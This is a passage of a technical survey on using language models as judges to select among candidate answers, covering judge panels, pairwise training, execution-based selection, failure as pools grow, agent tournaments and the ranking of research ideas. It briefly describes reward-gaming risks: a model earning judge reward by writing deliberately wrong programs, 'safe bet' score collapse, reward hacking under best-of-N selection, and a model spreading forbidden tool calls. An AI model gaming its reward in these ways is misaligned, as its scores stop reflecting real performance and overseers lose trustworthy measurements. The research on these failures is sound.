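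Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found more independence among weaker judges. Their main panel had ten judges, made by combining five small open models with two prompt styles. The average error correlation was 0.206, which gives 3.51 effective votes. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on a set of RewardBench pairs, but their error correlation was 0.56, so a panel of all three gave only 1.41 effective votes.

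Errors were about as correlated between strong models from different companies as between strong models from the same company. The cause is unclear. Mistakes in the reference labels could contribute, since accurate judges would all appear wrong on the same mislabelled pairs.

| Panel | Effective votes, RewardBench | Majority accuracy, RewardBench | Majority accuracy, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
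| Five open models | 2.77 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.41 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six strong and five open models | 3.83 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

More effective votes do not guarantee a better decision. On RewardBench, the three strong models beat the mixed panel of 11 because the panel's open models were much less accurate. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset on answer safety, the strong models had little advantage in accuracy and the mixed panel did best. Hossain and colleagues stress that the effective number of votes describes the variance of the average vote and can't predict the majority's accuracy. A developer has to measure both accuracy and shared errors on examples with trusted answers.

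### Separate criteria

A judge that has to assess everything at once may give too much weight to whatever stands out. Kwok and colleagues therefore judge whether an attempt at a Terminal-Bench task succeeded by using a separate prompt for each of three criteria: whether the attempt meets all the task's requirements, whether the final output has the expected form, and whether the logs show signs of failure. The attempt's score is the average over the three criteria.

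The judge favoured the successful attempt in 78.3% of pairs with all three criteria, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% with a single criterion, depending on which one. An attempt may look complete but leave an error in its logs, and a separate question about errors makes the judge check for it.

Part of the gain of about two or three points could come from averaging three evaluations instead of one, since evaluating the same question repeatedly also raised accuracy in this study. A fair test would compare three different criteria with three evaluations of one criterion. Splitting the judgment into criteria also can't correct an error that affects all of them. If the judge misunderstands the task, it will probably misjudge both the requirements and the output.

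Checklists gave mixed results for Subramanian's decision models. The checklist questions covered criteria such as correctness, completeness and whether the answer follows the instructions, and a few were written for each prompt. On LLMBar, they raised the accuracy of four weaker judges by 8 to 17 points. Among the five strongest, the only statistically significant gain was 6.9 points, for one model on one benchmark. The strong models may already check these criteria without a checklist.

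### Training a model to compare

Training can change the judge's preferences. Singh and colleagues developed V1-PairRL, which trains one model to write programs and to compare them. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The model receives a reward of 1 for a program that passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. It then reads two of its own programs and scores each one, and its reward for judging depends on how close those scores are to the test results.

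Let y_i be 1 if program i is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let v_i be the model's score for it, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The reward for each score is 1 − |v_i − y_i| if the score is within 0.2 of y_i, and 0 otherwise. The reward for the comparison is the average over the two programs. If one program is correct and the other isn't, scoring them 0.9 and 0.1 respectively gives a reward of 0.9, scoring both 0.9 gives 0.45, and scoring both 0.5 gives 0.

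The cut-off at 0.2 prevents what Singh and colleagues call the "safe bet" collapse. Without the cut-off, a score of 0.5 always earns half the reward, so the model can end up giving every program that score, which makes it useless as a judge.

The model could also earn easy rewards as a judge by writing empty or obviously wrong programs and then marking them as wrong. To prevent this, the training uses only pairs with at least one correct program.

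Singh and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 24,000 programming problems to judge programs in pairs, and another copy to judge them one at a time. Each copy then wrote 16 programs per problem and chose one by the method it had learned. On an earlier LiveCodeBench set, the copy trained on pairs scored 53.9% and the other 47.4%. Its lead was 6.8 points on the newer set and 7.3 on CodeContests.

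They also ran the same pairwise tournament with V1-PairRL and a copy trained only to write programs. V1-PairRL did better again, by 3.6 points on one of the LiveCodeBench sets. But its single attempts were also better, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on the two LiveCodeBench sets and 8.7 on CodeContests. Each model chose from its own programs, so better candidates could account for much of the advantage. Both models would have to rank the same pool of programs to show whether training raised the judge's ceiling.

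Keeping the judge's training up to date also seems to help. In another version, the model learned to judge from programs it had written before training began, and it did worse on all three benchmarks than the version that judged its latest programs. As the model gets better at writing programs, it makes different mistakes, which a judge trained on its early programs may miss.

### Running the two programs

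A judge that only reads code has to predict what the code will do. Running the code shows what it does, but this helps the judge compare two programs only if they behave differently on the chosen input. In *S** (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a language model chooses inputs intended to reveal such differences.

The method starts with programs that have already had some debugging on the problem's public tests. Like GenCluster, it clusters them by their outputs on test inputs that a model writes. For each pair of clusters, it takes one program from each and asks the model for inputs on which their outputs would differ. It runs both programs on those inputs and shows the results to the model, which picks the better program. The winning program's cluster gets a point, and the method finally returns a random program from the cluster with the most points.

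The model compares two actual outputs and picks the one that fits the problem better, without having to work out the correct output in advance. For many tasks this is easier, since checking that a list is sorted takes less work than sorting it by hand. Running the programs also reveals crashes and timeouts. In the earlier example of assigning elements to groups, one large input would have shown that the brute-force program that isolated scoring selected was too slow.

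Li and colleagues compared four ways of choosing among eight debugged programs for each LiveCodeBench problem. All four first discarded programs that failed the public tests.

| Way of choosing | Programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | By Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | By GPT-4o mini | By QwQ-32B-Preview | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests only | 42.3% | 54.6% | 54.1% | 64.3% | 53.8% |
| Generated tests | 42.3% | 57.8% | 55.2% | 65.9% | 55.3% |
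| Judge reads the code | 42.3% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 68.6% | 55.7% |
| Judge sees outputs on chosen inputs | 44.5% | 58.3% | 57.3% | 69.7% | 57.5% |

Running the programs on chosen inputs gave the best result for all four models, so some errors by the judge that only read the code came from missing information. However, the average gain over that judge was only about 1.8 points, and Li and colleagues ran each experiment once. They report an average of 53.1% for generated tests and conclude that such tests don't improve on the public ones, but their four individual results average 55.3%, which suggests a small improvement.

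Execution did not close the gap to a perfect selector either. On CodeContests, the full method reached 48.5% with programs by o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, while perfect selection from the same programs would have given 58.2%. With GPT-4o mini, the figures were 23.0% and 28.5%. The model may fail to find an input on which the programs' outputs differ, or it may misread the problem and prefer the wrong output. In the second case, the judge is still firmly wrong despite accurate evidence. These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at both steps.

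*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) uses execution to choose between programs without a judge. A model writes several tests for each candidate, with expected outputs. The system runs every candidate on all the tests and returns the one that passes the most, so the choice depends on the quality of the tests. A test with a wrong expected output penalizes correct programs, and a test that every program passes doesn't help choose between them. The method therefore trains the model to write tests that are both correct and hard to pass.

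*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes SkyCoder, a variant of S* that works without public tests. SkyCoder compares two programs' outputs on each chosen input, gives both programs a point if the outputs match, and selects the program with the most points. Unlike S*, it doesn't use a model to decide which output is right, so programs that make the same mistake raise each other's scores, as in a majority vote.

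The results of running programs can also be used to train the model that writes them. *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (2026) runs a model's candidate programs to determine which are better, then trains the model on the differences. With a single attempt, the trained model is nearly as accurate as the original model was when it wrote several candidates and judged them. Where this works, a system can get much of the benefit of a tournament without running one for every new problem.

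## What the plateau limits in best-of-N selection, search and the ranking of research ideas

A better judge or more evidence in the prompt can raise the plateau, but usually leaves it below pass@N. In best-of-N selection, where a system writes N candidates and returns one, this gap means the system sometimes returns a wrong answer even though it also wrote a correct one. These mistakes can do more harm when later steps depend on the judge's choices. They are hardest to measure when nobody knows the right ranking, as with research ideas.

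### Correct answers left in the pool

Buvanesh and colleagues measured the shortfall for two models on mathematics, programming and puzzles, with 128 candidates per problem. SCORPIO's accuracy stopped rising at an average of 14.3 percentage points below pass@128, so on about one problem in seven the system returned a wrong answer even though the pool contained a correct one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 9 points, but with only eight candidates per task.

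The gap tends to grow with the pool. When GPT-OSS-20B judged its own answers to the HMMT problems in V1-Infer's Swiss tournament, the gap grew from about 6 points with 8 candidates to 11 with 128. It grew by a similar amount on LiveCodeBench. The olympiad programming tournament showed a similar pattern with pools of up to 5,000. In the GPT-OSS-20B experiments, accuracy had levelled off at every pool size, so too few comparisons alone can't explain the wider gap in larger pools.

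### Why a larger pool can mislead the judge

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) is an early analysis of the problem for a simpler kind of selection, in which a model writes programs until one passes a set of unit tests and the system returns that program. Some wrong programs also pass, because the tests are incomplete.

Suppose that each attempt at a problem is correct with probability c, and is wrong but passes the tests with probability f. The first program to pass is then correct with probability

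c/(c + f),

however many attempts the system allows. On an easy problem with c = 0.5 and f = 0.01, this is 98%. On a hard one with c = 0.01 and f = 0.04, it is 20%. The easy problem takes about two attempts and the hard one about 20, so a larger allowance mostly adds answers to hard problems, and most of those answers are wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues saw this on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using a much larger test suite to find the wrong programs that had passed. The share of wrong programs among those returned rose with the number of attempts. They then scored each correct program 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even if computation were free. On the hard problem above, an accepted program would be worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 4 = −3 on average, so returning nothing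 would be better.

For any single problem in this setup, accuracy approaches a limit but never falls. Ranking is riskier, because the system keeps looking at new candidates after it has found a correct one. Suppose that 20% of attempts at a problem are correct, and 0.8% contain a mistake so persuasive that the judge ranks them above every correct answer. The system succeeds if the pool contains a correct answer and no persuasive mistake, which has probability

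0.992^N − 0.792^N.

| Candidates, N | pass@N | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 57% |
| 8 | 83% | 78% |
| 16 | 97% | 86% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 77% |
| 128 | 100% | 36% |

A rare mistake hardly matters in a pool of eight but is likely to appear in a pool of 128. Extra rounds don't help, because this judge has no noise to average out.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out the general case for reward models, which are trained to score answers. The system returns the top-scoring answer, so it succeeds when the best-scoring correct answer beats the best-scoring wrong one. In a small pool, this depends mainly on whether correct or wrong answers score higher on average, but in a large pool it depends on which group has more extreme high scores.

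If both kinds of score follow normal distributions, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers, accuracy rises and then falls whenever μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c. The top wrong score catches up with the top correct one at a pool size of roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, increasing the difference between the means from 1 to 1.5 raises n* from about 7 to about 90. A modest improvement in the scoring model can therefore make much larger pools useful. The formula is only a rough guide to the best pool size, since it ignores how many of the answers are correct.

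Yano and colleagues also had six leading reward models score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so in a large pool a wrong answer can get the highest score. As the pool grew, accuracy often improved much more slowly than pass@N, and in some settings it flattened or fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also found that accuracy rose and then fell on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that as the pool grows, selection increasingly favors actions whose predicted scores are too optimistic.

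These studies score each candidate in isolation, so their results may not carry over fully to tournaments. V1-Infer's accuracy rose slightly between 8 and 128 candidates instead of falling. One likely reason is that the mistakes that fool a judge are often common. If most of a model's attempts at a problem contain the same convincing error, a pool of eight already includes it, and 120 more candidates do little further harm. Rare persuasive mistakes would lower accuracy as the pool grows, but gains on some problems can hide this decline in a benchmark average.

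A system can limit the damage by stopping earlier or by not always picking the top-scoring candidate. Yano and colleagues estimate the two score distributions while the model is still writing answers, and stop when they predict that more answers would lower accuracy. This raised accuracy on problem sets where large pools did harm, but not on those where accuracy kept rising. In the robot study, choosing at random among the high-scoring candidates, with higher scores more likely to be picked, gave a modest benefit.

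### Search repeats the selection step

In best-of-N selection, a wrong verdict at the end loses one answer. A search procedure also uses the judge to decide which unfinished attempts to continue. Buvanesh and colleagues tested such a procedure with a model that pauses after every 2,048 tokens, up to four times. At each pause, the judge estimates how likely each unfinished attempt is to reach a correct answer, and the system drops the lowest-rated quarter. If no attempt finishes early, 128 attempts become 96, 72, 54 and then 41.

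An attempt that would have succeeded has to survive every cut. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each of four cuts, it has a 66% chance of surviving them all (0.9⁴), and it can still lose the final selection. The judge also has less evidence at each cut than at the end, because an unfinished attempt may not yet contain the step that makes it right or wrong.

Scoring each unfinished attempt three times instead of once during the search raised final accuracy by 2 to 6 points, depending on the model and benchmark. Noise is still large at one to three evaluations, so this gain is compatible with a later plateau. With GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, the search scored 10 points higher than the better of two other methods, one relying on the model's confidence in its own words and the other on a judge trained mainly on mathematics. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, where single attempts already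 succeed often, the confidence method reached about the same accuracy as the search without any judge calls. The search still fell short of pass@N.

### Aggregation can spread a mistake

Another way to use a pool of answers is to write new ones from it. In recursive self-aggregation (RSA), the model reads a few randomly chosen answers and writes one that combines and improves them. It does this N times to fill a new pool, then repeats the process for several rounds. There is no separate judging step, so the model has to recognize good material as it writes.

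Buvanesh and colleagues ran ten rounds of RSA on LiveCodeBench with GPT-OSS-20B. Accuracy improved from round to round, but a pool of 128 ended 6 points lower than a pool of 8, despite using about 16 times as much computation. The gap between accuracy and pass@N grew from roughly 12 points to 26, so pass@N itself must have risen by about 8 points. V1-Infer's accuracy rose by about 2 points over the same increase in pool size.

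For example, one problem asked for a complete program in a single reply, but the model sometimes tried to call an outside tool to test its code, which the benchmark does not allow. In the pool of 128, such replies rose from 5.8% in the first round to 40% in the last because the model imitated the ones it read.

A larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer for the model to imitate. If 5.8% of answers contain tool calls, a pool of eight has a 62% chance of starting with none, while a pool of 128 almost certainly has some. If the model reads four answers at a time from the larger pool, about 21% of its prompts will include at least one with a tool call. This may explain why tool calls stayed rare in the small pool, although this is only one problem and others may go wrong in different ways.

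Adding a judge largely fixed this. After each round, SCORPIO scored the whole pool, and only the top half could appear in the next round's prompts. On this problem, tool calls almost disappeared and accuracy rose from 40% to 87%. Across the benchmark, larger pools now improved accuracy instead of lowering it.

This example is favorable because a judge can easily spot a reply that contains no finished program. If the judge consistently preferred a common wrong algorithm, the same pruning would remove correct programs and fill the next round with copies of the error. RSA can also lose correct answers on its own. Singh and colleagues found that pass@N fell with every round of aggregation, which means that on some problems the last correct answer disappeared from the pool. A tournament doesn't rewrite its candidates, so a correct one stays available even when the judge ranks it low.

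### Tournaments between coding agents

Selection and reuse also occur together in software agents, whose attempts consist of dozens of commands and their results. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model made 16 attempts at each task, summarized each one, and compared the summaries in a knockout with eight votes per match, for a total of 120 comparisons. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the knockout raised the success rate from 67.4% to 73.6% on SWE-bench Verified and from 40.6% to 54.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benefit of extra votes began to level off at about eight per match.

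Kim and colleagues found that comparing summaries worked better than comparing full records for both models they tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 9-point gap arose with summaries too, so their finding makes it less likely that showing the judge everything would have closed the gap. Comparing pairs also worked better than comparing groups of 4, 8 or 16, although SCORPIO's groups of four did well on shorter answers.

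In a second stage, the system stops the knockout when four attempts remain and gives their summaries to the model, which makes 16 new attempts. Another knockout picks the final one. On 100 SWE-bench tasks, the average success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts rose from 72.7% in the first stage to 79.3% with the selected summaries, compared with 76.9% with four summaries drawn at random.

The success of the new attempts depended strongly on which summaries the first knockout had kept. When all four summaries came from successful attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 99.2% of the time on SWE-bench. With two from successful attempts it succeeded 55.5% of the time, and with none 0.1%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the selected experience directly drives the next stage. Much of the pattern must come from task difficulty, however, since a task on which all four selected attempts failed is usually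 hard. The comparison with random summaries avoids this problem and shows a smaller effect of 2 to 3 points.

Errors still show signs of compounding. All 16 attempts failed on more tasks in the second stage than in the first. Kim and colleagues explain that when few attempts succeed, the knockout often keeps at most one of them, and the model then learns mainly from failures. The second stage also added much less than the first. After another 16 attempts, Sonnet's final score on Terminal-Bench was 56.8%, only 2.2 points above the first knockout's result.

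### When to write new candidates instead

No judge can select a correct answer from a pool that has none. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) therefore uses the judge's criticism to write new candidates. The method first picks a winner from a small pool. If every candidate gets a low score, or too many of the judge's questions remain open, the model writes repaired versions of the winner and the runner-up, and a third solution that takes a new approach. The method discards duplicates and invalid answers, then judges the rest against the original winner.

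The tests covered two models and eight benchmarks, with three to five initial candidates per problem. The method beat plain selection in nine of the 16 model-benchmark pairs, tied in four and did worse in three. The largest gain was 4.0 points, for Qwen3-32B on graduate-level science questions, and the largest loss was 0.6. On LiveCodeBench, the method solved some problems for which every initial candidate was wrong, which a tournament among those candidates could not have done.

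The gains are mostly small, and the method uses more calls than plain selection. The comparison does not show whether using those calls for a larger initial pool would have worked as well. Pass@N also has much more room to grow with only three to five candidates than in a pool of 128.

Developers can use a benchmark to see whether a better judge or new attempts could raise the score more. Kwok and colleagues chose among five GPT-5.5 attempts at each Terminal-Bench V2 task. A better judge could have added at most another 5.6 points, and the last 7.9 points to a perfect score required new attempts. Buvanesh and colleagues measured a 14.3-point gap with pools of 128, which left much more to gain from a better judge.

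Generating more independent candidates has diminishing returns even when selection is easy. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 long tasks, such as writing fast GPU code and formal proofs, where a program can score every attempt. Best-of-N still levelled off quickly. With a budget of 100 agents, ten teams of ten did better than 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Final accuracy can therefore level off because of the model generating the candidates as well as the judge, and pass@N helps to distinguish the two causes.

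### A Swiss tournament of conference papers

The researchers could measure all these gaps because they knew which answers were correct. A research idea has no answer key, and its value may become clear only after months of work. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) built an agent that wrote 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. About 95% were near-duplicates, which left roughly 200 per topic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then ranked them in a Swiss tournament.

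To check this judge, Si and colleagues used 1,200 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose review scores are public. They rewrote the papers as project proposals and asked models which paper in a pair had been accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time. They then ran the Swiss tournament on all the papers and compared the average review scores of the ten highest-ranked and the ten lowest-ranked. The last column below, which is not from the study, gives the approximate number of papers that would still be unbeaten, since each round halves that group.

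| Rounds | Top ten | Bottom ten | Difference | Unbeaten papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.28 | 5.72 | 0.56 | 600 |
| 2 | 6.14 | 5.24 | 0.90 | 300 |
| 3 | 5.83 | 4.86 | 0.97 | 150 |
| 4 | 5.94 | 4.99 | 0.95 | 75 |
| 5 | 6.42 | 4.69 | 1.73 | 38 |
| 6 | 6.11 | 4.81 | 1.30 | 19 |

Si and colleagues chose five rounds for their agent because the difference between the two ten-paper average review scores was largest there, at 1.73. The drop to 1.30 at six rounds is probably noise rather than evidence of a plateau or decline. If review scores vary between papers with a standard deviation of about one point, the difference between two ten-paper averages has a standard error of about 0.45, and the drop is only 0.43.

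The tournament was also too short to determine a top ten. After five rounds, about 38 papers had won every comparison, so unless another rule separated them, the choice of ten was arbitrary. Bringing the unbeaten group below ten would take seven rounds.

Most of the improvement came from the bottom of the list. The average score of the lowest-ranked papers fell by about a point over the first five rounds, while the average for the highest-ranked papers showed no clear trend. This suggests that the judge was better at finding weak papers than at finding the best ones, which is the skill an agent needs to select one excellent idea. When the lead author picked 49 ideas by hand from the agent's output, only 17 were among the 49 that the tournament had selected.

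### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

Review scores are also opinions. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out. A language model had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which other experts scored from 1 to 10 without knowing where the ideas came from.

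| Ideas | Expected effectiveness | Effectiveness after the experiments | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the model | 6.00 | 4.13 | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| By experts | 4.83 | 4.78 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before the experiments, the reviewers preferred the model's ideas. Afterwards the experts' ideas scored higher, though with 43 projects the difference is not statistically significant. But scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts' ideas on every measure used in both reviews. For most measures, an idea's score before the experiments was only weakly correlated with its score afterwards. For the model's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

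Experts gave the first set of scores, so a model judge that predicted expert opinion perfectly would have made the same mistakes. More rounds of comparing proposals could not have corrected them, because the missing information came from the experiments. When the candidates are programs, running them before comparing them provides similar information in minutes, but each of these experiments took weeks of a researcher's time.

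The ideas came from a 2024 model. Current models may write better ones, but judging ideas remains difficult. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 comparisons of research ideas by active researchers and tested 14 models as judges. The models' preferences differed from the researchers', especially on whether an idea was feasible. Even if the judges matched experts, they might still predict results poorly, because experts' forecasts were poor in the execution study.

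### Why a rising Elo rating is weak evidence

Google's AI co-scientist, a 2025 system that proposes biomedical hypotheses, ranks them in an Elo tournament. Elo ratings can rise for several reasons other than better hypotheses, so a user who sees the leading hypothesis gain points as the system runs may wrongly conclude that the hypotheses are improving.

Ratings start out equal and spread apart as results come in, even if the hypotheses and the judge's preferences stay the same. Suppose every hypothesis starts at 1,200 and the judge prefers one of them in 75% of its comparisons with average opponents. Its rating will climb towards about 1,390, because odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a lead of 191 points.

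The highest rating also tends to rise with the number of entrants. If 100 hypotheses are equally good and their ratings contain random errors with a standard deviation of 40 points, the leader will be about 100 points above the average by luck. In the usual rating system, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser drops, so weak newcomers that start at 1,200 and lose will pass points to the hypotheses above them, which can raise the leader's rating further.

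Some increases do reflect a change in the hypotheses. If a system rewrites its hypotheses in response to a model's criticism, and new versions keep beating old ones, it is getting better at producing what the judge prefers. The tournament result would look the same whether the judge prefers the new versions for sounder science or for more detail, more confident wording and fewer visible weaknesses.

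Ratings can stabilize in the wrong order if the judge's errors are consistent. A hypothesis that the judge undervalues will stay low, and the system may never have written the best hypothesis.

Checking the ranking requires evidence that does not depend on the judge. One option is to run the same tournament on questions with known answers and see whether higher-rated answers are more often correct. If they are, that supports the judge on those questions, but open problems in biology are different because the evidence needed to settle them may not exist yet.

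Laboratory experiments are more direct but expensive. Si and colleagues note that the work on Google's system and on a similar one tested only one or two ideas by experiment, too few for statistical conclusions. Successful tests show that a system can produce a useful hypothesis, but they are little evidence that its ranking is accurate. If 30% of the hypotheses in a pool would succeed, two chosen at random would both succeed 9% of the time. To find out whether the tournament adds anything, researchers would also have to test hypotheses from the middle and bottom of the list, without telling the experimenters how each one ranked.
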